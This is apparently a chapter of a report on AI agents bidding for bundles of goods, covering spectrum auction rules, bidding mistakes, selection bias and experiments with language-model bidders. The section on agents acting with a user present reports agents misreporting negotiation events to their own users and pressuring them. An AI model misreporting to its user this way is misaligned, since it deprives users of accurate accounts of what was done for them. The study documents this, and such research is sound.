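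Newer models should therefore misread fewer statements and do better when a comparison depends on numbers, a weakness that Soumalias and colleagues list. But they can only guess at information the user never gave, based on what people are usually like. Ellis and Huang got much the same results when they repeated their analysis with GPT-5.4. In the 80-word student statement that Soumalias and colleagues print as an example, the student sorts the courses by priority but never says that any two go well together or overlap.

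## What spectrum auctions show about bidding for packages

Language models have so far bid for bundles only on behalf of simulated users, so the best evidence on how real organisations do it comes from sales of radio spectrum. Mobile operators pay billions for licences, which are strong complements because a network needs enough spectrum in enough places. The operators prepare carefully. In *Strategic Complexities in the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, Gretschko, Knapek and Wambach (2012) draw on their experience advising bidders to recommend simulations with automated rivals and mock auctions for senior managers. Regulators in Britain and Canada have also published the bids, which companies would normally keep secret.

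Even these bidders often fail to tell the auctioneer what they want. Software could remove the difficulties that come from a lack of time or attention, but an AI agent would still face those that come from the auction's rules.

### Two ways to sell licences

From the mid-1990s, regulators mostly used the simultaneous multi-round auction:

1. The auctioneer offers all the licences at once, and bidders can raise the highest bid on any of them by at least a set increment.
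2. After each round, the auctioneer announces the new highest bids.
3. Each licence carries a number of points, often based on the population it covers. A bidder can't bid for more points in one round than it did in the round before, so it has to keep bidding to stay in the auction.
4. The auction ends when nobody raises a bid, and the highest bidders pay what they bid.

Every bid is for a single licence, which is risky for a company that needs several. *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Ausubel and Baranov, 2014) gives the example of a bidder that wants New York and Washington together. If it bids more for each licence than that licence is worth alone and wins only one, it still has to buy that one. Economists call this the exposure problem. The laboratory in the earlier example had the same problem when it bought compute and then failed to get the dataset.

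The combinatorial clock auction, which economists first proposed in 2003, removes this risk by taking bids for packages:

1. In the clock phase, the auctioneer announces a price for each type of licence, and each bidder names the package it wants at those prices.
2. The auctioneer raises the price of every type that is in excess demand and asks again, until none is.
3. In the supplementary round, bidders submit sealed bids. They can raise their earlier bids and add other packages, within limits that depend on what they did in the clock phase.
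4. The auctioneer takes all the bids from both phases and finds the combination with the highest total. Each bidder can win at most one of its packages.
5. Winners pay VCG prices, or somewhat more if some group of bidders had offered the seller a better deal.

A clock round is a demand query, and the supplementary round lets bidders state a value for any package. But the auctioneer doesn't ask about particular packages, so bidders have to work out which ones are worth valuing.

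### How an activity rule tests bids for consistency

Both formats have an activity rule to stop bidders from hiding their intentions until the end of the auction. The points rule is the simplest kind, but it can block honest bids. Suppose a company would pay 100 for licence X, which carries four points, or 95 for licence Y, which carries two, and wants only one of them. At prices of 50 for X and 40 for Y, it prefers Y, so it bids for Y and keeps only two points. If the price of Y then rises to 60, the company prefers X but can no longer bid for it. The points rule also allows parking, in which a company bids for licences it doesn't want to save its points for later.

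Later clock auctions added a test of revealed preference, which checks whether a bidder's choices could come from a single valuation. If a bidder chose package x₁ at prices p₁ and now wants package x₂ at prices p₂, the test requires

x₂ · (p₂ − p₁) ≤ x₁ · (p₂ − p₁).

This means the new package can't have risen in price by more than the old one. The switch from Y to X passes because Y's price has risen by 20 and X's hasn't changed.

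Suppose the laboratory bids in two clock rounds. Compute (C) costs 60 and data (D) costs 5 in both rounds, while the price of priority (P) rises from 10 to 35.

| Package | Value to the laboratory | Surplus in round 1 | Surplus in round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CD | 90 | 25 | 25 |
| CDP | 120 | 45 | 20 |

An honest laboratory bids for the full set in round 1 and for CD in round 2. The full set has become 25 more expensive and CD's price hasn't changed, so the switch passes. The opposite order would fail because no valuation fits both choices. Choosing CD in round 1 would imply that priority adds at most 10 to the value of CD, while choosing the full set in round 2 would imply that it adds at least 35.

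Canada's 2014 auction combined the two rules. A bidder could bid on a package that required more points than it had if the package passed the revealed-preference test against every earlier round in which the bidder had given up points.

### How an early mistake can block a true bid

The same reasoning limits the bids in the supplementary round. If a bidder chose package y in a clock round, then its bid for another package x must satisfy

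bid for x ≤ highest bid for y + (price of x − price of y),

at the prices of that round. In Canada, this applied to the final clock round and, for larger packages, also to rounds in which the bidder had reduced its demand. Only the bid for the final clock package had no limit.

Suppose the laboratory is again bidding against the hospital (70 for C) and the archive (25 for P). The laboratory's agent has never asked what the full set is worth and assumes that priority adds nothing to compute and data. When priority costs 10, the agent therefore bids for CD, and it keeps doing so until the clock phase ends. Before the supplementary round, it asks the laboratory and learns that the full set is worth 120.

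By then it is too late to bid 120. The agent can bid the true value of 90 for CD, but at most 90 + 10 = 100 for the full set. With VCG payments, the result is the same as with the low bid in the first example. The archive wins P, and the laboratory's surplus is 20 instead of 25. Bidding more for CD would raise the limit on the full set, but the gap between the laboratory's two bids would still be at most 10, and the archive wins P whenever that gap is less than 25.

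The activity rule can't detect the original mistake, since it compares the laboratory's bids only with one another. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2015) gives a more extreme example. A bidder values three packages at 100 each, so it should always choose the cheapest, but it picks the most expensive in the first round and the middle one in the second. Its bids still look consistent, because they would be right for someone who valued the packages at 85, 75 and 55. An agent's bids can therefore misrepresent its user's preferences even if they pass every consistency test.

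### Experiments with both formats

*Efficiency, Auctioneer Revenue, and Bidding Behavior in the Combinatorial Clock Auction* (Bichler, Shabalin and Wolf, 2012) compared the two formats in experiments with two sets of valuations. One resembled the sale of a single frequency band, and the other resembled the sale of 24 blocks of spectrum across four bands at once. In the second, each of the four bidders could bid on up to 2,400 packages.

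According to a reanalysis of the data by Kroemer and colleagues, the multi-round auction averaged 98.5% efficiency in the larger market and the clock auction 89.3%. In the smaller market, the clock auction was no more efficient than the multi-round auction. The fuller version of the study, *Do core-selecting Combinatorial Clock Auctions always lead to high efficiency?* (2013), reports that the clock auction also raised less revenue in both markets.

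Missing bids were a major reason. In the larger market, bidders submitted an average of 8.33 packages in the supplementary round, about 0.3% of those available, and the auctioneer treated the rest as worthless to the bidder. Missing bids matter less in the multi-round auction because the auctioneer can add up bids on single licences to get a rough value for every combination.

It isn't clear why people bid on so few packages when they had time to bid on more. Bichler and colleagues suggest that they may not have fully understood the payment rule, or may have thought it impractical to bid on every package and chosen the ones that looked best. Some participants worked in pairs, learned about known tactics and had two weeks to plan, but their bidding in the clock auction was not significantly different from the others'.

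Kroemer and colleagues looked at inconsistent bidding as a second cause. They scored each of the 64 bidders on an index from 0 to 1, where 1 means all the bidder's choices fit one valuation and 0.9 means they fit only after allowing for errors of about 10% of the price of each chosen package. The median score was 1.000 for the clock bids alone and 0.938 with the supplementary bids. The experimenters had assigned the true values of all packages, so the researchers could also compare the clock bids with those values, and the median then fell to 0.816. For 57.2% of supplementary bids, the limit was below the package's true value.

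To see how much this mattered, Kroemer and colleagues simulated bidders who submitted their true values in the supplementary round, or the bid limit where it was lower. The table shows average efficiency for two kinds of clock bids.

| Extra packages per bidder | Clock bids that match true values | Clock bids that people actually made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.3% | 86.3% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
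| 50 | 99.1% | 95.1% |
| All | 100% | 95.0% |

When simulated bidders kept the clock bids that people had made and then bid on every package, they still lost 5% of the value. People lost 10.7%, so poor clock bids account for roughly half of that loss, and missing or inaccurate supplementary bids account for the rest. The split is approximate because the two problems affect each other.

### Bids in Britain, Canada and Austria

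Real companies also don't bid on most packages. In Britain's 2013 auction, the largest bidders could each bid on 750 packages. Vodafone submitted 94 supplementary bids and Telefónica 11. In Canada's 2014 auction, a national operator could choose from about 375 quadrillion packages. Bell and Telus submitted around 545 supplementary bids each, while Rogers, which paid 62% of the total revenue, submitted about a dozen. Some of the missing packages would have had no chance of winning, so these counts don't measure how much value was lost.

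Nobody outside the companies knows their true values, but Kroemer and colleagues found signs that the limits held back bids here too. In Britain, the median consistency score fell from 0.995 for clock bids alone to 0.811 with supplementary bids included. The median supplementary bid was 92.3% of the highest amount the rules allowed, and Vodafone's median was 98.1%. Many Canadian bids were exactly at the limit. Kroemer and colleagues think many of these companies would probably have bid more if the limits had been higher.

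Austria's 2013 auction suggests another explanation for bids at the limit. Three bidders submitted more than 4,000 supplementary bids between them. More than 65% of these were for the largest packages the rules allowed, at prices close to the limits for those packages. *Gaming in Combinatorial Clock Auctions* (Janssen and Karamychev, 2013) quotes a statement in which the regulator said that such bids had little chance of winning but had a large effect on what the other bidders paid. The regulator estimated that revenue would have been about €1 billion instead of €2 billion without them.

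A bid at the limit may therefore be lower than the company's true value, or be for a package the company doesn't expect to win and may not want. Like the split bids in Mirage, such bids are poor evidence of what the bidder wants.

### Why a company might not bid its true values

With VCG payments, a losing bid costs the bidder nothing but can raise the price for others. Kroemer and colleagues give an example with two identical licences and two bidders who each want one. If each bids $5 for one licence, both win and pay nothing. If the second bidder also bids $9 for the pair, each still wins one licence, but the first now pays $4, because without the first bidder the second's winning bid would have been $9 instead of $5. The second still pays nothing.

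Companies have reasons to raise what rivals pay, since they will compete with the other winners afterwards and a rival that pays more has less to spend on its network. Managers also look bad if a competitor gets similar spectrum for less. In Switzerland's 2012 auction, one company paid about 482 million francs and another about 360 million for almost the same licences. An agent asked only to maximise the user's surplus has no reason to submit or withhold a bid that only raises rivals' payments. It would have to ask whether the user cares what rivals pay, because questions about the value of bundles won't reveal that.

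Truthful bidding in the clock phase isn't always best either, because rivals can see some of what happens there and react. In an example from Gretschko and colleagues, bidder A values two lots at 14 and a single lot at nothing. Bidder B values two lots at 15 and a single lot at 11. If both bid truthfully, B wins both lots and pays 14. But suppose A keeps bidding in the clock phase until it has offered 16 for both lots. B can no longer win with a truthful bid, so if preparing supplementary bids takes any effort, B may not bother. A then gets both lots for well under 14. The plan is risky, because if B submits its true bid of 15 anyway, A pays 15 for lots it values at 14. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, show that the format has a wide range of equilibria, including some in which bidders ask for more than they want and some in which they ask for less.

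Budgets add to the difficulty, because a budget can mean several things when winners pay less than they bid. Janssen and Karamychev list three possibilities: a company might never bid above its budget, bid above it only on packages that can't win, or bid any amount as long as it expects the payment to stay within budget. Gretschko and colleagues say that companies usually choose the first, and that finance chiefs want close control over spending. But a company that follows this rule may lose packages it could afford. In the British auction, winners paid on average 56.5% of the final clock prices of their packages. At that ratio, a company that refuses to bid more than £100 million may give up a package that would have cost it less than £60 million. An agent therefore needs to find out which kind of limit the company means, as well as the amount.

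Bidders may also be unsure which packages matter. If the limit from the final clock round applies to every package, and demand equals supply at the end of the clock phase, the supplementary round can't change who wins what. A bidder can then ignore most packages, but it can also push up its rivals' payments without risk. The British regulator, Ofcom, left out this limit in 2013 for that reason. The supplementary round then reallocated 19.3% of the licences that bidders had been due to win, weighted by points. Gretschko and colleagues quote calculations that, to be sure of keeping its final clock package, Vodafone would have had to bid 245% of the package's final clock price, and Niche, a smaller bidder, 1,092%.

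### The case for the clock auction

Ausubel and Baranov argue that the format's package bids remove the exposure problem, and that payments close to VCG prices give bidders less reason to ask for fewer licences than they want in order to keep prices down. The experiments may also have favoured the older format, because Bichler and colleagues limited the synergies between licences to 80%. They acknowledge that some real bidders may have stronger synergies, which would make bidding on single licences riskier. In the simulations, the clock auction was fully efficient when bidders submitted their true values for every package.

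The clock auction's supporters have also changed its rules over time. Ausubel and Baranov propose checking each new bid against the bidder's whole history, because comparing rounds two at a time can miss a contradiction that involves three. They prove that this stricter test never blocks a truthful bidder and always leaves the bidder a legal option besides quitting. They also want to let bidders add OR bids for extra licences on top of their final clock package. In January 2014, the Canadian government announced that it would allow OR bids in its next auction, which had 318 licences. By then, nine countries had used the clock auction to sell the frequencies freed up by digital television. Over the previous few years, regulators had chosen it for more major spectrum sales than any other format.

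The proposals would help with missing bids and some contradictions, but they would not stop a company from pushing up its rivals' payments. A stricter test also gives a bidder less room to correct an early mistake.

### Bidding with software instead of a team

Kroemer and colleagues say that people find it hard to bid consistently on dozens or hundreds of licences, and that doing so probably requires automated agents. An agent that calculates every clock bid from one stored valuation will automatically pass the consistency test, so contradictions caused by haste or poor arithmetic should disappear.

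Contradictions that come from learning will remain. The laboratory's agent bid correctly for the valuation it had in the clock phase, then learned that the valuation was wrong. Agents should therefore ask about a larger package before they first switch to a smaller one, because that switch limits later bids. A user may also have good reason to change its valuation during an auction, for example if rivals' bids suggest that a licence is worth more than the user thought. A strict activity rule treats this the same as manipulation.

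Software can only partly solve the problem of missing bids. It can submit 2,400 bids in an instant, but the user still has to supply the information behind them. In the simulations, 50 extra packages were enough for 99.1% efficiency when the clock bids were accurate, which is somewhat encouraging. But the simulated bidders used their true values to pick those packages, and an agent would have to find them without knowing those values.

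The strategic problems apply fully to AI agents, because they come from the payment rule and rivals' behaviour. Faster software might make them worse, since an agent could easily submit thousands of bids like those in Austria.

Kroemer and colleagues also question the purpose of the clock phase if agents do the bidding. If every agent starts with a fixed valuation, the clock phase amounts to a sealed-bid auction held before a second one. The clock rounds would still help an agent with an incomplete valuation, because it could use the prices to choose which packages to ask the user about next. But those prices are a poor guide to what the user will pay. In the experiments, winners paid on average 59.1% of the final clock prices.

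### Mistyped bids and outdated instructions

A bidder can know exactly what it wants and still submit the wrong bid. In late 1995 and early 1996, several companies accidentally added extra zeros to their bids in auctions run by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). Those auctions took bids on individual licences over multiple rounds, but the same mistake could happen in a package auction.

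| Company and licence | Intended bid | Bid entered | Charge after the FCC's first reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta Trunking, Atlanta | $125,025 | $125,025,000 | $45,594 |
| MAP Wireless, Rockford | $2,268,002 | $22,680,020 | $206,400 |
| PCS 2000, Norfolk | $18,006,000 | $180,060,000 | $3,273,374 |

Under the rules at the time, a company that withdrew a high bid had to pay the difference if the licence later sold for less. Atlanta Trunking would have owed about $124.5 million for withdrawing its bid on a licence that sold for $531,000. The FCC's *Waiver of Bid Withdrawal Payment Provisions* (1996) reduced the charge for genuine mistakes but kept some penalty so that companies wouldn't make deliberate "mistakes" to learn what their rivals would pay. A company that withdrew its bid in the same round would pay at least one minimum bid increment, and one that withdrew in the next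 round would pay at least two. A company that waited longer owed the full amount, as did one that failed to withdraw in the same round late in an auction. The FCC later upheld these guidelines but waived the charges for Atlanta Trunking, MAP and a third company, Georgia Independent, whose mistaken bid for Chattanooga the FCC put at $119,720,000.

Such errors were rare. One participant in the C-block auction, where PCS 2000 and MAP made their mistakes, counted three reported cases in about 11,500 bids. An agent that sends bids directly to the auctioneer wouldn't leave a stray zero in a form, and a simple check against the user's value would catch most errors of this size.

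PCS 2000 made matters worse by how it explained its error. In *PCS 2000, L.P., Request for Waiver of Section 24.704(a)(1)* (1996), the FCC accepted that the bid was a mistake and cut the charge, but noted that the company had retracted parts of its first account. According to the FCC's *Broadband Block C Personal Communications Systems Facilities* (1997), the man who placed the bid had telephoned to blame the FCC's computer, and then had documents sent that appeared to show a bid of $18 million. The next day, one of his employees sent the FCC the original papers, which carried his initials and the time.

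The FCC's *PCS 2000, L.P* notice proposed a $1 million penalty against the company for misrepresentation and lack of candour. The FCC also ordered the man to show why it should not bar him from future auctions. Its *Westel Samoa, Inc. and Westel, L.P* order granted part of his request for reconsideration, and its *C Block PCS Licenses to Westel Samoa, Inc* (1999) reports that a judge approved part of a settlement. An AI agent's account of a mistake could also be wrong, so its user needs the instructions and bids recorded where the agent can't alter them.

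Another C-block case is closer to what could happen with an AI agent. The two principals of National Telecom PCS were often travelling and left their assistants to bid. The assistants followed outdated instructions and bid $241,000 for Dodge City and $648,000 for Williston, two licences the company said it didn't want. They had typed the amounts correctly, so a check for extra zeros would not have caught the mistake.

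The company asked the FCC to waive withdrawal charges of about $100,000. The FCC refused in *National Telecom PCS, Inc. Request for Waiver of Bid Withdrawal Payment* (1996), holding that a principal is responsible for what its agents do in the course of their work. Because the company had filed its request on the day the money was due instead of paying, the FCC also declared it in default on American Samoa, the only licence it had won.

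## How bids go wrong after the questions are answered

National Telecom's assistants were working from old instructions. An agent with current instructions and estimates that are right on average can still serve its user badly. It may choose the bundle it has misjudged most, bid something other than the value it was given, fill gaps in its instructions with its model's own preferences, or face a better agent.

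### Picking the bundle that looks best

Suppose seven bundles are equally valuable to the laboratory. Its agent's estimates of their values are right on average, but each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10. The agent picks the bundle with the highest estimate. Since the bundles are equally valuable, this is the one with the most favourable error, and the agent overestimates its value by about 13.5 on average.

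Smith and Winkler (2006) described this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages 0.85. For N options, the overrating is the standard deviation of the errors multiplied by m, the average highest value among N draws from a standard normal distribution. m is 1.35 for seven options, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000, so an agent that compares more bundles overrates its choice by more.

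The problem is smaller when the bundles really differ, because the best one is then more likely to win on merit. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results but found the same pattern. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula:

average overrating = (standard deviation of the errors) × √(1 − λ) × m,

where λ is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences in value. For seven bundles and errors with a standard deviation of 10, it gives these figures:

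| Standard deviation of the true values | λ | Average overrating of the chosen bundle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 13.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Overrating a bundle does no harm if all seven are equally good and worth buying, but it is expensive when none is worth buying. Suppose each bundle costs 10 more than it is worth to the laboratory. An agent that considered only one bundle would buy it by mistake 16% of the time, while an agent that picked the best-looking of the seven would make a bad purchase 70% of the time.

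Errors in bundle values are rarely independent, because bundles share items. An agent that overvalues compute overvalues every bundle containing it. This can make the problem worse when the agent builds a bundle item by item. Suppose 20 items each cost 2 more than they are worth, their values add up, and the agent's error for each item has a standard deviation of 5. The agent will buy the items it overvalues by more than 2, about seven on average, and lose the user about 14 in total.

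An agent that reports a full valuation and leaves the choice to the auctioneer has the same problem. The auctioneer looks for the highest total reported value, so it tends to give users the bundles their agents have overrated. If the goods are worth the same to everyone, as resellable compute might be, the most optimistic agent wins. Arbuzov calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate would beat nine rivals with imperfect estimates only about once in 500 auctions, when all nine guess too low.

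Agents that choose this way also favour goods they know little about. If the agent's error has a standard deviation of 20 for one dataset and 5 for six equally good ones, it picks the unfamiliar one about 38% of the time instead of about 14%.

Testing the average error over all bundles wouldn't reveal this, because that average is zero. A tester would have to compare the agent's estimates for the bundles it bought with what those bundles turned out to be worth. Selection also gives agents some reason to discount inferred values, although a flat 25% discount would be right only by luck.

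### When a larger choice stops helping

In *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, Liang (2025) asks how far a larger pool of options can make up for an agent's inaccurate picture of its user. The paper models a dating platform where each person is a point with k attributes. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is scattered evenly inside it, and closer people are better matches. In person, the searcher meets m people at random and picks the closest. On the platform, an AI clone represents each person with a random error in every attribute, and the platform picks the person whose clone is closest to the searcher's clone.

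Even unlimited search on the platform doesn't find a perfect match, because two clones can coincide when their errors cancel a real difference between the people. With one attribute and errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the platform's lowest achievable average distance is about 0.056. Meeting m people gives an average distance of 1/(m + 1), so 17 meetings do better than searching an infinite number of clones. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings always does better than unlimited search on the platform.

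With enough attributes, that number falls to two. In a ball with many dimensions, almost everybody is near the edge, and one random person is at an average distance of k/(k + 1). Choosing the closer of two people improves on this by

k / ((2k + 1)(k + 1)),

or roughly 1/(2k). Unlimited search on the platform improves on it by an amount that shrinks faster than 1/k, so two meetings eventually win. In Liang's simulation with 10,000 candidates, this happened at about 150 attributes.

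The result is less dramatic than it sounds, because at 150 attributes meeting people hardly helps either. One random person is at an average distance of 0.993, and the closer of two is at 0.990.

The model also assumes very poor clones. It keeps everyone within a distance of 1 however many attributes there are, so adding attributes makes people differ less on each one, while the clone's error on each stays the same. At 150 attributes in the simulation, a typical difference on one attribute is about 0.08 and a typical clone error is 0.22. An agent that has learned the laboratory's deadline, payment and cost of delay knows far more about what the laboratory wants than such a clone would. Liang notes that the result may not matter in practice if only a few attributes count, or if a few predict the rest.

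Other assumptions don't fit bundles well. The model has no prices, and it assumes that people judge a match in person without error, whereas 15% of the Wharton students reversed their choice when they saw the same two schedules again. Sellers can also describe compute precisely, so most of the uncertainty is about the user. (Data is an exception.)

More options bring limited gains when an agent's errors are large, while better information has no such limit, and this difference does carry over. Liang shows that, for any fixed number of attributes, the platform's best match approaches a perfect one as the clones' errors approach zero.

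In an extension of the model, the platform represents some people more accurately than others. It favours those people, even though the two groups are otherwise identical, and with enough attributes it picks them almost every time. This is the opposite of what happened with the unfamiliar dataset. The platform picks the clone at the smallest distance, and errors usually make a clone look further away than the person is. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimated value favours options with large errors. The direction of the bias depends on how the agent scores its options, so a tester should check which goods the agent favours.

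### Turning a known value into a bid

Even when an agent is given an item's exact value, it may bid a different amount. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this in single-item auctions with three bidders. Each language model received a value between $0 and $49. The winner paid the second-highest bid, so the best bid was the value itself. In a second version, the price rose from zero and each model chose at each step whether to stay in. The table shows the average gap between bids and true values.

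| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low, and all did better in auctions where the price rises. A bidder that values the item at $25 but bids only $20 against two truthful rivals gives up about a tenth of its expected surplus.

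The models wrote a short plan before each bid, and the most common plan was to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin. This makes sense only when winners pay their own bids. GPT-4o's bids differed little between payment rules, averaging 82% of its value when winners paid their own bids and 88% when they paid the second-highest bid. With three bidders, standard theory recommends about 67% and 100%, respectively.

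Zhu and colleagues then told the models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay. This cut the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95, even though none of the 600 plans written under this instruction repeated the point. Asking the models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned it from 2% to 43% but didn't improve the bids. A user therefore can't judge an agent's bidding by how well it explains itself. Telling the models to be risk-averse raised the average error to $4.71, so a user who asks an agent to be careful may get worse bids.

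Newer models mostly avoid this problem. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were off by an average of 3 cents under the standard description of the sealed auction. But when the instructions described the same payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70 and Gemini's to $2.24, while the two OpenAI models were unaffected. Claude often worked out the bid that would be right if winners paid their own bids.

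*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) studied rankings instead of bids, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents played roles such as job seekers to be matched with five companies. Each agent knew its own true ranking and everyone else's, which makes it easier to gain by lying. The researchers ran each combination of rules, preferences and setting 100 times. The table shows how often the reported ranking matched the true one.

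| Rule | Is honesty always best? | Language models | People in earlier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

In deferred acceptance, applicants work down their lists and each company provisionally keeps the best applicant so far. The adjusted version gives some applicants better places but can let applicants gain by submitting a false ranking. In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. The comparison between models and people is closest for the first two rules, because both received the same instructions.

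The models didn't always report their preferences truthfully when honesty was the best strategy. Under top trading cycles, where applicants in effect swap their priorities, a true ranking is the best one, but Gemini's reports were mostly 70–90% truthful. Truthfulness was about four percentage points lower when the agents were job seekers than when they were applying to schools or nurseries, although the rules were the same. Under the Boston mechanism, which rewards some false rankings, the models often misreported and often got better places by doing so.

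Neither experiment involved bundles. Package auctions have more complicated payment rules, and most add an activity rule, so a given model would probably make more mistakes there. These mistakes are at least easy to test for, because the tester doesn't need to know anything about the real user. The tester can give the agent an invented valuation, describe the rules in the market's own words and check the bids.

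### Preferences the user never stated

Users' instructions rarely settle every trade-off, and an agent may settle the rest according to its model's own tastes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured how twelve models feel about risk. The models chose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. Buchanan and Foster then fitted the formula

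value = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²),

with both figures in percent. A higher β means a stronger dislike of risk.

Every model was risk-averse, but β ranged from 0.0031 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. It was about 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Suppose a user can choose between a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 10% and a return of 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. The formula ranks the first option higher with GPT-4o's β and the second higher with GPT-4o mini's. A user who switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4o mini to save money would therefore also get a less risk-averse model.

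The laboratory faces this kind of choice when it can buy compute now but may not get the dataset later. In the earlier example, it gained 20 with both and lost 20 with compute alone, so with a 60% chance of getting the dataset, buying compute has an expected gain of 4. Two agents with the same correct bundle values could still make opposite decisions.

The models' choices also depended on things that should be irrelevant. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one because of its position in the list. Adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse than one of the original two often changed how strongly a model preferred one of those two over the other. But the models never preferred a portfolio with a lower return and higher risk, and their rankings were mostly stable, so these effects change decisions mainly when two options are almost tied, which is when a bidder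 in a clock auction switches packages. A tester can check for this by reversing the order of the bundles or adding a useless one.

The models in this experiment couldn't reason before answering, so an agent that reasons at length may behave differently. Retraining can also change a model's default preferences. Buchanan and Foster retrained Llama 3.1 towards a β of 0.0045 and measured 0.00456 on choices the model hadn't seen.

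### How an agent changes when its user is present

In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found mixed results on whether checking in with the user during a negotiation keeps an agent faithful. Their 11,200 runs covered seven negotiation games and eight models. In one condition, the agent received its user's preferences in writing and negotiated alone. In the other, it could consult a user, played by another language model, who had to approve the final deal.

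Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but they showed no significant gain in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods, such as food, water and firewood. Those games are the closest to bidding for bundles, because players benefit both from finding good trades and from holding out for more.

Agents with a user were also more likely to present a flexible preference as a fixed demand, doing so in 17.35% of runs, compared with 2.92% when the agent worked alone. In one case, the user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". An auction agent could make the same mistake through its bids alone. If the laboratory says it would like eight nodes and the agent treats eight as the minimum, the agent will never bid for four, even though four were worth 40.

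In 14.3% of runs, the agent misled or improperly pressured its own user at least once, most often by misreporting what had happened in the negotiation. One agent urged its user to accept a price, claiming the seller wouldn't go lower, though the seller had never said that. The rate was 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Even when the user answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you", the average rate was 8.6%, and the gain in earnings disappeared.

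These lapses were almost uncorrelated with earnings, so a user can't detect them from the quality of the deal. They show up only when somebody compares the agent's reports with the record of the negotiation, which Pan and colleagues did with a language model.

The user's presence may not have caused all of the change. An agent working alone had the full preferences, while an agent with a user had to ask for them, so some errors may have come from missing information. Sealed bids also give an agent fewer chances to invent claims to rivals, but an auction agent still has to tell its user what happened.

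### When the other side has a better agent

Project Deal, a trading experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, tested what happens when agents have the same information but different abilities. Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel on Slack and used the same short interviews for all four. Each of the 69 employees had $100 to spend.

In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Until the end, nobody knew about this difference or which market would count. The one that counted had more than 500 listed items and used only Opus agents.

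| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Deals per person, Opus instead of Haiku | About 2 more |
| Price of the same item in the mixed markets, sold by Opus instead of Haiku (44 items) | $3.64 higher |
| Effect of an Opus seller on the price, all markets | $2.68 higher |
| Effect of an Opus buyer on the price, all markets | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold, Opus instead of Haiku | 6.6 percentage points higher (could be chance) |

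The average price was $20.05, so having Opus as a buyer saved about 12%. The gap was sometimes much larger. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bike for $65 when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did. The average effects may be somewhat too high, because they cover only completed deals and Opus may have found better opportunities.

The choice of model mattered more than the user's instructions. Some employees told their agents to bargain hard, but this had no detectable effect on whether their items sold or what they paid for purchases. Their items sold for about $6 more, mostly because these employees had set higher asking prices in the interview.

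A higher price moves money from buyer to seller without changing the total value of the trade, so a measure of market efficiency would miss most of this inequality and capture only the deals that Haiku failed to make. Users' fairness ratings did not reveal the inequality either. Users rated each deal on a seven-point scale, where the two ends meant that the deal had wronged one side or the other. Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. These similar ratings are weaker evidence of equal fairness than they seem, because if the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a strong agent that overcharged when selling and underpaid when buying would still average about 4.

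The rankings are more informative, because people compared everything their agents had bought and sold in each market. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen ranked their Opus result higher and 11 their Haiku result, a split that could easily be chance (p = 0.345). Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. But with only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, so the experiment doesn't establish whether most people would prefer it.

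The man who ended up with two identical snowboards had a different problem, because his agent missed that the second was a substitute for the first. Suppose one snowboard is worth $80 to him and a pair is worth $85. The second adds only $5, but an agent that values it by itself will pay up to $80. Better negotiation would have lowered the price without correcting that valuation.

Project Deal was a market of separate deals, with no package auction to find the best combination of trades, so its price gaps are evidence about bargaining. Under VCG payments, a winner's price depends on the other bids, so skill at haggling would matter less. A better agent could still gain an advantage by learning its user's values more accurately and finding the packages worth bidding on.

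## Deciding how much authority to give the agent

Users who can't be sure an agent has their values right can still limit how much it may spend and what it may decide alone. The most common limit is a budget. Companies have long set budgets for the people who bid on their behalf, and economists have studied when this works.

### When a budget can't control a bidding team

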